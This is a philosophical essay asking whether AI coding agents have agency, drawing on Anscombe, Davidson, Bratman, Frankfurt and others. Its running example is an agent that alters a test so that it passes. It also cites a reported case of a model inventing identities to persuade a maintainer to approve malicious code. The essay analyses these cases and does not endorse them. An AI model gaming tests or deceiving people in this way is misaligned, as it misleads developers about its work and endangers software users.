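Anscombe also thought that people have a special kind of knowledge of their own intentional actions, which she called practical knowledge. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney give the example of a man sketching a robot, who doesn't have to watch his hand to find out what he is drawing. Following the philosopher John Schwenkler, they list three conditions: the man knows that he is sketching, he knows this without observing himself, and he can explain why he is sketching without observing himself.

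Anscombe used a shopping list to illustrate the difference between an intention and a record. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the record. But if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought, and he should correct the basket because the list sets out what he is meant to buy.

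A coding agent that has altered a test can easily answer the question "Why?", perhaps by saying that it wanted the test to pass. But the model may have composed that answer by reading the transcript of its earlier steps, much as the detective in Anscombe's example lists what a shopper buys by watching him. If the agent wrote "I will change the test" before making the edit, the sentence can't be a record of the edit, though it could still be a prediction. The sentence would be more like the shopper's own list if the agent, after editing the wrong file by mistake, corrected the edit instead of rewriting the plan to match it.

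### Davidson's causes

Davidson's main addition, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), was that a person's reasons must also cause the action. For him, a reason consists of a belief and a "pro attitude", which is a desire or something like it. A woman may want to annoy her brother and believe that singing will annoy him, yet sing only because she is happy. She has a reason to sing but doesn't sing for that reason, and Davidson's explanation is that her wish to annoy him didn't cause the singing.

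In "Agency" (1971), Donald Davidson argued that an event is a person's action if and only if what the person did was intentional under some description. Suppose a man pours away a cup of coffee because he thinks it is tea. He didn't intentionally pour away coffee, but he did intentionally pour away what was in the cup, so pouring away the coffee was his action. If somebody had knocked his arm and spilled the coffee, the spill would not be his action, because he wouldn't have spilled it intentionally under any description.

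This makes agency easier to establish than it may seem, because behaviour has to be intentional under only one description. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asks which intentional actions a language model's replies would be, and which beliefs and desires would motivate them. The coding agent's behaviour could be described as altering the test, making the test pass, doing what the developer asked or producing a likely continuation of the text. Anyone who denies that the agent acts has to deny that its behaviour is intentional under any of these descriptions.

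A belief and a desire can also cause the right movement without producing an intentional action. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His belief and desire caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and they say that an action is intentional only if a belief and a desire cause it "in the right way". Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

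The same problem could arise in a machine. Suppose a coding agent has states that resemble a belief that a test is blocking its progress and a desire to remove it. These states lead it to write such a long passage about the problem that the software cuts off its next command halfway, and the shortened command happens to delete the test. The states caused the outcome that the desire was for, but only by accident. So researchers who find a goal-like state inside a model would have to show that the state guided the output, not just that it had some effect on it.

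### What intentions do

Davidson first thought that intentions could be reduced to beliefs and desires, but he later abandoned this view, as Longin (2020) notes in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. Bratman argued that intentions are states in their own right in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which belief-desire-intention programs draw on. A person can spend weeks wanting to go to a concert and also wanting to go to a dinner on the same evening, but an intention to go to the dinner settles the choice.

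Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister in Leeds on Saturday. On Bratman's account, her intention has four roles:

1. **It controls conduct.** If nothing changes, she will go on Saturday. A desire would only have been one influence among others.
2. **It resists reconsideration.** She doesn't reopen the question whenever something else looks attractive, though she would if her sister fell ill.
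3. **It prompts reasoning about means.** She has to work out whether to drive or take a train, and when to leave.
4. **It rules out incompatible options.** If a colleague proposes a meeting in London on Saturday, she doesn't weigh it against the visit as though both were open.

Her plan on Monday doesn't include a train time or a seat. Plans are usually partial, and people fill in smaller steps as they need them. *Agents and Philosophy*, an online guide to language-model agents, includes this point in its summary of Bratman. Partial plans let people with limited time and attention coordinate what they do over weeks without working everything out at the start.

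### The argument in premises

The case against AI agency can now be stated as follows:

1. Agency is the capacity for intentional action.
2. Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions.
3. AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions.
4. Therefore, AI systems lack agency.

The conclusion follows from the premises, though premise 3 is stronger than necessary. If intentional action requires all three kinds of state, a system with beliefs and desires but no intentions still lacks agency.

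Some accounts of agency reject premise 1, the standard definition, because they don't start from intention. Longin objects that it excludes too much even among human beings, since many everyday actions are automatic and young children seem to act without the full set of mental states. According to Facal, the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished three kinds of agency at the 2026 symposium in Montreal. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds reflection on those states. If Sebo is right, premise 1 defines intentional agency, and the argument shows only that AI systems lack that kind. Its defenders can accept this, since they would still have shown that AI systems lack agency in the standard sense, but they would not have ruled out other senses worth having.

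Premise 2 needs more care, because Bratman gave a counterexample to a simple version of it. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target, and he knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both. He shoots at both anyway, to improve his chances of hitting one, and hits the one on the left. He hit it intentionally, since he was trying to and succeeded through skill. But he can't have intended to hit the left target in particular. If he had, he would for the same reason have intended to hit the right one, and it would be irrational to intend two things he knew he couldn't both achieve.

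So an intentional action requires some intention, but not always an intention to do that very thing. If a coding agent's plan doesn't include "alter the test", that alone doesn't prove that the agent altered the test unintentionally. Anscombe's followers would object to premise 2 for a different reason, because she didn't think that mental causes make an action intentional. Someone who prefers her account would have to argue that AI systems lack practical knowledge.

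### Hattiangadi's denial

Much of the dispute is about premise 3. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, defended it at the symposium. In Facal's summary, she argued that current language models are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. She also denied that greater intelligence would automatically bring agency. She said that people naturally interpret behaviour in terms of intentions, and that they are mistaken when they treat a resemblance in behaviour as evidence of actual intentions.

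*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) explains the reasons for this more clearly. In its example, a woman called Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. Whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intends to convey. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model that produces the same sentence has no such intention, so nothing determines what its sentence means.

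Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require a speaker to have a conscious thought about meaning before each word. An implicit intention is enough, and they describe one as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. If Sita's thought about the animal explains why she speaks, then she intends to talk about the animal. They give several reasons to doubt that a language model has anything comparable:

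- It breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and it represents "bat" with the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever meaning is relevant.
- Its training rewards it for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together, and any implicit intention is to predict the next one.
- It doesn't answer questions as people do. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls which train goes there and says so. A model calculates which token is likely to come next, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

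The point about "bat" holds only at the start of the calculation, when the model gives the token the same vector each time. Each layer then changes that vector based on the surrounding words, so by the later layers "bat" in a sentence about caves has a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. This removes one reason for saying that the model couldn't mean the animal, though it doesn't prove that it does.

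Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that criticisms based on training confuse what a model learned to do with how it does it. If the best way to predict text is to build an internal model of the things the text describes, training will tend to produce one. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet people have beliefs about trains. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) quotes a similar suggestion from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that beliefs "might very well be helpful for making good predictions about tokens". But their usefulness isn't evidence that a particular model has beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether it does as largely an empirical question.

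Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition supports the same conclusion. If an implicit intention is a connection between a representation and behaviour, then whether a model has one depends on what happens inside it, and a description of its training can't settle that. Their argument is also about the meaning of text, but when a coding agent issues a command to delete a file, the computer deletes it whether or not the command means anything to the model.

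### Original and derived intentionality

John Searle's objection would still apply even if researchers found representations of bats and trains inside a model. He distinguished intentionality that a state has in its own right from intentionality that something has only because of how people use it. A person's belief that it is raining is about the weather whether or not anyone interprets it, while the sentence "It is raining" is about the weather only because English speakers use it that way. Philosophers usually call these original and derived intentionality, though Searle called the first "intrinsic".

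Searle used the Chinese room, a thought experiment from "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), to argue that computers have only derived intentionality. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the shapes of the characters and pass back suitable answers. The answers convince the people outside, but he doesn't understand a word. The rulebook plays the part of a program, so Searle concluded that following a program is never enough for understanding.

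Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A functionalist can say that the man's head would then contain two sets of states, only one of which he could report in English. The two sides then mostly restate their opening positions, because the functionalist thinks the right causal organisation is enough for understanding and Searle takes the example to show that it isn't.

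Longin applies a similar distinction to agency. He argues that only intentionality that emerges from the system itself can support intentional action, and that developers put the representations into AI systems from outside. The second claim is plausible for a program in which someone has typed that "R1" stands for a room, but less convincing for systems that learn, since Longin says these develop their own internal representations.

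Some philosophers have argued that a language model's output has derivative meaning. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, which intends nothing but can still produce a meaningful copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the copy is meaningful, because the photocopier preserves what Carson wrote, but they deny that a model preserves its sources in the same way. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that a model's answers can be true or false because they refer derivatively.

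None of this would give the model an intention, however. A photocopier can reproduce a confession that someone meant to rob a bank without itself having meant to rob one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of language might imply that a model's words are about things in the world, but would leave open whether the model uses them intentionally.

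### The functionalist reply

Functionalists deny premise 3, or at least deny that anyone has shown it to be true. They hold that any state with the same causal role as a human belief or desire is a belief or desire, whatever its origin. Sekatskaya argues that there is a strong case for such states in language models. She cites Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found an internal workspace in Claude models that affects how they work through multi-step problems before writing anything. She says this work shows that nobody can dismiss the idea of machine thought without argument, but that researchers still have much to learn about how closely it resembles human thought.

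How easily a machine counts as having beliefs and desires depends on how much the definitions require. *Can AI systems have free will?* defines a belief as a state that represents how the world is, and a desire as a state that either represents an outcome to aim for or ranks several outcomes. Many AI systems have both by this standard. But a digital thermostat comes close to having them too, because it stores a temperature reading and a target temperature, which suggests that the definitions leave out something important.

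*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents that keep written records of what they believe, want and plan. It concludes that many theories would count them as having beliefs and desires. For instance, one theory holds that thinking uses an inner language, and these agents already use English as theirs. But a theory that requires beliefs and desires to work as they do in human psychology might exclude these agents, because their machinery is so different. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, but they treat dispositions to act as a separate matter. A model could represent the world well without being disposed to act in any particular way.

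Evidence that an agent has beliefs and desires would therefore not be enough to show that it has intentions. A functionalist can look specifically for something that plays Bratman's four roles, and in a coding agent the obvious candidate is its written plan.

### A coding agent's plan and Bratman's four roles

The most detailed evidence comes from Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*. They examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix real software faults, each using one of four language models. The standard instructions included a plan to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, edit the code and check the repair. In other runs, they removed the plan, changed it or repeated it every five steps.

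The plan came from the instructions, so the experiment tested whether the agent would follow somebody else's plan. A person can read an instruction without forming an intention to follow it. Still, a plan that an agent writes for itself usually affects later steps in much the same way, as text that the model reads before choosing what to do.

The plan had some control over the models' conduct, since all four fixed fewer faults without it. Its wording also made a difference. When Liu and colleagues deleted only the step of reproducing the fault, two of the models took that step less consistently than when they had no plan. But this control was loose. Liu and colleagues describe the plan as advisory because nothing in the software enforced it, and three of the four models tended to skip the reproduction step. The models also followed much of the standard plan when nobody had given it to them,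 probably because of their training, so they may have taken some of its steps anyway.

Resistance to reconsideration fits the agent less well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan loses influence as the transcript fills up with code and error messages. With every model they tested, the agent fixed more faults when they kept repeating the plan. People need reminders too, so this alone doesn't rule out an intention. But losing track of a plan is different from reconsidering it. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault when the problem was easy, which may have been a sensible revision of the plan or just a habit.

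Liu and colleagues' measure of compliance can't separate these possibilities. It multiplies three proportions and takes the cube root: how many of the plan's steps the agent took, how many it took in the right order, and a figure that falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of step that the plan doesn't mention. An agent that finds the code, edits it and submits the result without any testing scores:

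(0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

An AI agent that skips planned testing gets the same score whether it judged the testing unnecessary or lost track of the plan halfway through, although only the first would count as reconsidering.

The plan most resembles an intention in prompting reasoning about means. If the plan includes reproducing the fault, the model has to work out what the new test should contain, where to put it and how to run it. Without a plan, the two DeepSeek models in the study mostly went straight from finding the code to editing it. The written step seems to have raised problems that the models then tried to solve, just as the woman's decision to visit Leeds raised the question of how to get there.

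The agent's plan differs most clearly from an intention in how it handles incompatible options. In one version of the plan, Liu and colleagues told the agent to edit the code before reproducing the fault, but when it ran on one model, Devstral-small, it still reproduced the fault first. In the running example, suppose the agent's own plan is to repair the faulty function and leave the tests alone. If the plan worked as an intention, the agent would rule out altering the test, or it would notice the conflict and either drop the edit or revise the plan. In an ordinary loop, the plan is more text for the model to take into account, and the model can still choose any edit the software permits.

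People also break their resolutions, and an occasional lapse is compatible with an intention, but routine indifference to the plan is not. Someone who intends to give up smoking and accepts a cigarette usually recognises a conflict. If the resolution never affected any of their choices, they would not have had the intention. The case for an intention would be much stronger if the agent had instead planned to alter the test, passed over chances to repair the fault and returned to the alteration after a failed attempt.

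The four models in the study are no longer among the most capable, and newer ones may keep to their plans better. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reviews research that found even state-of-the-art models followed instructions imperfectly. A developer could also add software that blocks any action that conflicts with the plan. The whole system would then do the filtering, so any intention would belong to the system and not to the language model alone.

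The plan does part of what an intention does, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that AI systems have no intentions at all, but it doesn't show that they have them either. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods for matching internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile, so looking inside the model may not settle the question.

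### Does intention need consciousness?

Someone who thinks that intending requires experience would not count a plan as an intention even if it filled all four roles. Searle gave the most serious argument for this view in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A person who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O. The same glass would satisfy either desire, and the person might reach for it in the same way. Searle argued that facts about behaviour or brain cells can't determine which of the two the person wants, and that the difference lies in how the water seems to the person. He accepted that people have unconscious beliefs and desires, but only because these could in principle become conscious.

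If he is right, the argument applies directly to intention, because actions are intentional only under some descriptions. The coding agent's edit might be an attempt to make the test pass, to please the developer or to produce a likely continuation of the text. If experience alone could determine which of these the agent intended, an agent with no experiences would have no particular intention.

However, intentions seem to function even when people aren't experiencing them. The woman who is going to Leeds on Saturday still intends to go while she is in dreamless sleep on Friday night. Searle can reply that she could become aware of the intention when she wakes. But while she is asleep, it must already be an intention to visit her sister, so something other than present experience makes it about her sister. Differences in function can also distinguish one description of a goal from another.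 Someone who wants water will ignore a bottle labelled "H₂O" unless they know what the label means. Similarly, a researcher could arrange for the test to pass while the developer was still complaining, and see whether the agent stopped.

The functionalist argument is stronger, at least for intentions as Bratman describes them. Searle shows that something has to determine what an intention is about, but he doesn't show that only consciousness could do it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly allows people to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models under certain conditions, because these states need not involve anything metaphysically demanding, but it recommends more caution about conscious experience. Its examples don't include intentions, but Bratman doesn't mention experience when he describes the roles intentions play.

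Anscombe's account may be harder for a machine to satisfy. Zhang and Varshney argue that giving reasons is something people do with others who can understand and challenge them, and that AI systems can only simulate this because they aren't conscious. But they give little argument for the assumption that AI systems aren't conscious. Practical knowledge also may not require experience, since Anscombe defined it as the knowledge people have of what they are doing without observing themselves. A machine that kept track of its own aims in that way might have something close to practical knowledge, even if it had no experiences.

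### What the phrase would mean

If the argument succeeds, "an agent without agency" would mean a system that takes in observations and selects actions, in AI's sense of "action", but does nothing that is intentional under any description. It would be an agent only in what *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) calls the "lightweight technical sense" of the word.

Without intentions, the coding agent would still have altered the test, much as a storm can break a window. But it would not have cheated, if cheating requires an intention. The developer who started the agent and the people who trained the model would still have acted intentionally, though perhaps none of them intended the edit.

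An agent without agency could still be active, complex and hard to control. It could pursue a target through many obstacles, outperform the people who built it and do a great deal of damage. Premise 3 covers only existing AI systems, so a later system whose plans played all four of Bratman's roles might have agency even if today's systems have none.

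## Accounts of agency that do not start from intention

Many philosophers think the standard account of agency is too demanding, because animals that probably form no intentions still seem to do things. Some of these philosophers base agency on control, others on the way living things keep themselves alive. Some of the resulting accounts count a bacterium as an agent but exclude every existing AI system, while others would readily include a coding agent.

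### Frankfurt's spider

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt compared two spiders. One walks along the ground. The other's legs move in the same pattern, but only because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the walking spider is doing something. Raising an arm differs in the same way from having somebody else lift it.

Frankfurt used the example to argue that intention can't be what makes a movement an action. *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, breaks his argument into five steps, which in plainer words are:

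1. Spiders sometimes act, and sometimes things merely happen to them.
2. The contrast is the same in human beings.
3. Spiders have no intentions and don't deliberate.
4. So intention can't explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So intention can't explain it in human beings either.

Step 3 may be wrong about some spiders. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* discusses *Portia labiata*, which hunts spitting spiders by making a detour to avoid their line of fire and attacking from behind. This looks a lot like planning. The same slides quote Buehler (2019), who thinks that spiders very likely lack conceptual intentions but that many animals without them still control what they do flexibly. Frankfurt needs only one example of an animal that controls its movements without intending anything.

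The move to step 5 is more doubtful. Lungs can't explain how fish breathe, but it doesn't follow that they can't explain how people breathe. Likewise, intentions might give people control over their movements even if something simpler gives spiders control over theirs. Frankfurt's example would still show that there is a general kind of control that doesn't depend on intentions, and agency below the level of intention requires no more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Frankfurt in describing the purposeful behaviour of animals as a low-level type of active doing.

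Frankfurt called this control "guidance". On his definition, behaviour is purposive if some mechanism would correct its course when anything interfered, and if whatever caused the interference doesn't also explain the correction. The mechanism may never be needed. A driver coasting downhill may be so satisfied with the car's speed and direction that she never touches the controls, yet the car is under her guidance because she is ready and able to intervene. A researcher would therefore learn little about guidance from watching a coding agent alter a test once, and more from making the test file read-only and seeing whether the agent looked for another way to change it.

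The guidance account also simply explains the case of Davidson's climber, whose nerves made him drop his companion. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that people hesitate to call this intentional because the climber had lost control of his grip, and that a theory of action should therefore start from control, not from the mental states that caused the movement. He accepts that people have intentions and that these matter to agency. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticizes existing versions of the theory and prefers Anscombe's approach.

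Frankfurt's definition doesn't settle whether a machine acts. A thermostat's behaviour is purposive, because it turns on the heating if someone opens a window and the room cools. But purposive behaviour is action only if the agent guides it. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen, and a mechanism in the body guides that movement, not the person. Frankfurt could distinguish the person's guidance from the mechanism's because he assumed that the person was an agent. A thermostat has only the mechanism, so people will say that the thermostat guides its own behaviour if they already regard it as an agent, and will otherwise treat that behaviour like the widening of the pupils. Frankfurt's account therefore needs a further explanation of what makes guidance a system's own.

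### Three biological conditions

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde offered such an account in 2009. They proposed that a system is an agent if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** Its own conditions of survival determine what counts as good or bad for it.
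- **Interactional asymmetry.** It regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to those norms, so that it is the source of what it does.

According to *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), a bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the molecules it consists of, including the membrane that separates it from the water outside. Because it has to keep making them, sugar is good for it and a chemical that damages the membrane is bad for it, whether or not anyone judges them to be. It also changes how it moves depending on where the sugar is. A thermostat responds to its surroundings too, but it was made in a factory, and a room at 5°C is bad only for the people in the room, not for the thermostat.

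Interactional asymmetry excludes some events that serve a creature's norms but aren't its actions. When a nurse turns someone in bed, that person benefits but, as Barandiaran and Almendros point out, is a patient and not an agent, because they haven't acted.

People also do many things that have no obvious connection with survival, such as writing philosophy papers. Barandiaran and Almendros explain these by extending self-maintenance from metabolism to habits. A person is also a network of habits, each of which persists by being exercised. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher works at getting a sentence right, which helps to keep her a philosopher. The norm she follows comes from an identity that her own activity maintains, much as the bacterium's norms come from its metabolism.

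### Applying the conditions to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not agents in this sense. They first published the argument in 2024 and revised it in 2025 to include models released up to the middle of that year.

A language model fails the individuality condition because people and equipment keep it in existence, and nothing it writes contributes to this. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the model, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it calculates. The model's activity also doesn't change the model in ordinary use, whereas the bacterium is largely a product of its own past activity.

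The model fails the normativity condition because its standards come from outside. Engineers chose the error measure that determines which changes count as improvements during training, and the model isn't at risk of falling apart if it does badly. Barandiaran and Almendros see a symptom of this in ChatGPT, which could often identify a mistake when a user asked about it but didn't notice the mistake on its own. That evidence has weakened, since models that write out their reasoning now often correct themselves midway without a prompt. But the argument from the absence of risk doesn't depend on this symptom, because a system can detect errors without having anything to lose by them, as a spelling checker does.

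The model comes closest to meeting the condition of interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a plain chatbot as passive, like something rolling downhill after a prompt has pushed it. But each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it partly reshapes the slope as it goes. Software that gives it stored notes, plans and tools increases this effect. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and recovers some control over his life by leaving himself notes and photographs. Similarly, a coding agent that consults its own record of failed repairs bases its next step on more than the developer's request.

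Coding agents have become much more capable since Barandiaran and Almendros wrote, but this hardly affects their verdict, because individuality and normativity aren't measures of performance. An agent could fix every fault in a program without making or maintaining any part of itself. A change in how people deploy agents might matter more. Suppose a company gave a coding agent a budget, let it earn money by fixing faults, and deleted it when it could no longer pay for its computing time. The agent would then have something like a condition for survival. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the company had imposed the condition and that the agent still didn't produce itself.

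It is less clear why acting should depend on producing oneself. A paralysed woman in intensive care depends on machines and nurses to stay alive, but she is plainly doing something when she spells out a letter by blinking. Barandiaran and Almendros can say that she remains a self-maintaining network of habits and interests. But if a network of habits is enough, metabolism is not required, and a program whose patterns of behaviour sustained one another might also qualify. Their account does not show that such a program is impossible, though no current coding agent is clearly an example. Critics also ask whether the boundary of a self-maintaining system exists independently of an observer's prior choices.

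Barandiaran repeated his verdict at the May 2026 symposium in Montreal, where he suggested that current AI is better understood as "intelligence without agency", in the words of Facal's report. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had earlier described language models in the opposite way, as agency without intelligence. They disagree mainly about what counts as agency, not about how the models work. Barandiaran reserves agency for systems to which outcomes matter, while Floridi requires much less.

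### A reinforcement-learning version

At the same symposium, Clémence Bergerot, a doctoral researcher at Humboldt University, applied nearly the same conditions to reinforcement learning and reached a milder conclusion. Facal reports that she found rudimentary forms of all three conditions. A reinforcement learner is distinct from its environment, influences it, and adjusts its behaviour to gain reward. But designers draw the boundary between learner and environment, choose the reward and limit what the learner can do, so she preferred to speak of degrees of agency-like capacities.

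Bergerot also discussed empowerment, a measure of how much control a system has over its environment. In its one-step form, the empowerment of a system in state s is:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the action, S′ is the next state, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits an observer would learn about the action by seeing the next state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in the current state.

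The thermostat from the earlier decision process has more empowerment when the room is cold. Heating a cold room makes it warm with probability 0.8, and not heating leaves it cold, so the thermostat's choice makes a large difference. Its empowerment there is about 0.62 bits, where 1 bit would mean complete control over which of the two states comes next. A warm room will probably stay warm whatever the thermostat does, so the thermostat's empowerment there is only about 0.11 bits.

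These figures would be the same for a faulty thermostat that never turned the heating on, because empowerment depends on what the available actions could do, not on which ones the system takes. They would also be the same whether the owner wanted a warm living room or a cold wine cellar. A system could therefore have a great deal of control without having any aim, which is why Bergerot said that empowerment strengthens the condition of influence by shifting attention from goals to control.

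### Goals that come from somebody else

A common reason for denying agency to AI systems is that other people set their goals. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill, made this case at the symposium. In Facal's account, he said that agency in philosophy involves interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness, and that AI agents have only the first two. The argument runs roughly as follows:

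1. An agent pursues ends of its own.
2. Other people assign AI systems their ends.
3. An end that other people assign to a system is not the system's own.
4. Therefore, AI systems are not agents.

Marion Korosec-Serfaty, a researcher at the Université du Québec à Montréal who studies how people work with AI, put the idea in Aristotelian terms. Natural beings have a source of purpose within them, whereas artefacts get their purposes from whoever makes or uses them.

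The usual reply is that human goals come from outside too. Evolution gave people hunger and an interest in sex, and parents and teachers gave them many of their ambitions. Jeff Sebo warned at the symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than human beings, who are also shaped by biology, upbringing and other influences.

This reply succeeds against premise 3 as it stands, because where a goal came from doesn't settle whose goal it is. A comparison with upbringing avoids the possible objection that evolution has no purposes of its own and so can't assign anyone a goal. A mother may want her daughter to become a doctor and spend years making her want it too. If the daughter then applies to medical school, she is acting, and the ambition is hers even though her mother deliberately produced it.

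However, the reply doesn't show that AI systems have goals of their own. The daughter can weigh medicine against other things she cares about and give it up, whereas a thermostat can't reconsider its setting. If this ability is what makes a goal one's own, it is unclear whether a coding agent's goals are its own. The agent may decline a request or abandon an approach, but it has usually learned when to do so from its developers' training. That training alone doesn't disqualify the agent, because the daughter also learned how to weigh her goals from her upbringing, so the agent should be judged by how well it can weigh its goals now.

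But the ability to reconsider is too demanding as a condition of all agency. Evolution fixed the goals of Frankfurt's spider, and the spider can't decide that catching flies isn't worth the trouble, yet it still acts when it walks. A defender of Cossette-Lefebvre's argument who accepts that the spider is an agent must therefore find another difference between the spider and the coding agent. The obvious one is that the spider starves if it fails. The argument from external goals then turns into the biological argument about normativity and is no stronger than it.

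Premise 2 is also too simple. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) discusses instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach an assigned goal. He gives the example of a cyber-security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented several identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. He treats such incidents as anecdotal evidence. The coding agent that edits its test is a smaller example. The developer gave it the goal of making the test pass, but nobody gave it the goal of changing what the test checks. Cossette-Lefebvre could still say that the ultimate goal came from outside, but that is also true of an employee who follows instructions.

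### Permissive accounts

In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined agents in a way that software can satisfy. They proposed three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without a direct prompt from outside.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

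A simple thermostat is interactive but not adaptable, because it never changes its own rules. A coding agent probably meets all three criteria. It is interactive because it edits files and receives the results, autonomous because it continues from step to step without further instructions, and adaptable because it changes its approach after a failed test. Someone might object that nothing has really adapted, since the language model's internal settings stay the same throughout. Floridi and Sanders would answer that whether a system counts as adaptable depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which of its features an observer takes into account. A learning program looks adaptable to someone who sees only its behaviour, but someone who reads the code sees it following fixed rules.

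Before introducing these criteria, Floridi and Sanders gave a much broader definition, on which an agent is anything that initiates a change in its environment. They conceded that a man and an earthquake would then both be agents. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that "cause" or "force" could be used just as well as "agent" here. She is right about the broad definition, but her objection doesn't apply to the three criteria, since an earthquake doesn't learn from experience.

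Van Lier prefers to call something an agent only if things can be up to it. Her test case is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system forms hypotheses and designs experiments for a robotic platform to run. Such a laboratory can work without a researcher, but people have usually fixed in advance how it forms hypotheses, so it might be autonomous or just automated at a higher level. She leaves the case open, and thinks having to argue about it is an advantage of the narrower definition.

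In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Those that also use a model of their environment to search ahead come nearer to the standard account, because he thinks they can do something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons. For example, a Go program that uses only its network goes straight from a position to a move. If the program also works out what the opponent could do after each candidate move, and chooses a move because it leads to a good position, its prediction and evaluation together produce the choice, much as a belief and a desire do on Davidson's account.

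A critic can reply that winning is good only by a standard the programmers supplied, but that repeats the argument from external goals. The program may discard its whole analysis after each move, so searching ahead falls short of intending, but Butlin's claim is about reasons and doesn't require commitment. For a language-model agent, it is hard to establish that it searches ahead at all, because what it writes about the consequences of an edit may not affect which edit it makes.

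### Group agents

Companies and courts are already agents without being single living things, which gives AI systems a precedent. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent by three features, which Fourie summarises from List's later work: states that represent how things are, states that represent how the agent would like things to be, and the capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. None of this requires a brain, and List thinks that social organisations and electronic systems, as well as animals, can have these states.

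List and Pettit argue that a company's views are not just a summary of its members' views. For example, three directors might agree to launch a product only if it is safe and people want it. Ana thinks it is safe and that people want it. Ben thinks it is safe but that nobody wants it. Carla thinks people want it but that it isn't safe. Most of the directors therefore think the product is safe, and most think people want it, but most oppose the launch. If the company adopts the majority views on safety and demand and reasons from them, it will launch the product even though Ben and Carla think it shouldn't.

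The main objection comes from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez. According to Fourie, Velasquez holds that a company's actions always begin with its members, and that only individual people have intentionality in their own right, because only they have conscious minds. On this view, people can treat a company as if it had intentions, but only as an analogy or a legal convenience.

The part of this objection about members doesn't apply to AI. When a company pollutes a river, somebody opened the valve, but when a coding agent alters a test, there may be nobody who did it or meant it to happen, and the agent's components aren't little people with intentions. The part about conscious minds does apply, but it repeats Searle's claim about programs. The precedent of group agents therefore gives only limited support to the case for AI agency. It shows that agency needn't belong to one organism, but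 every group agent so far has included human beings who do the understanding.

### Degrees and levels

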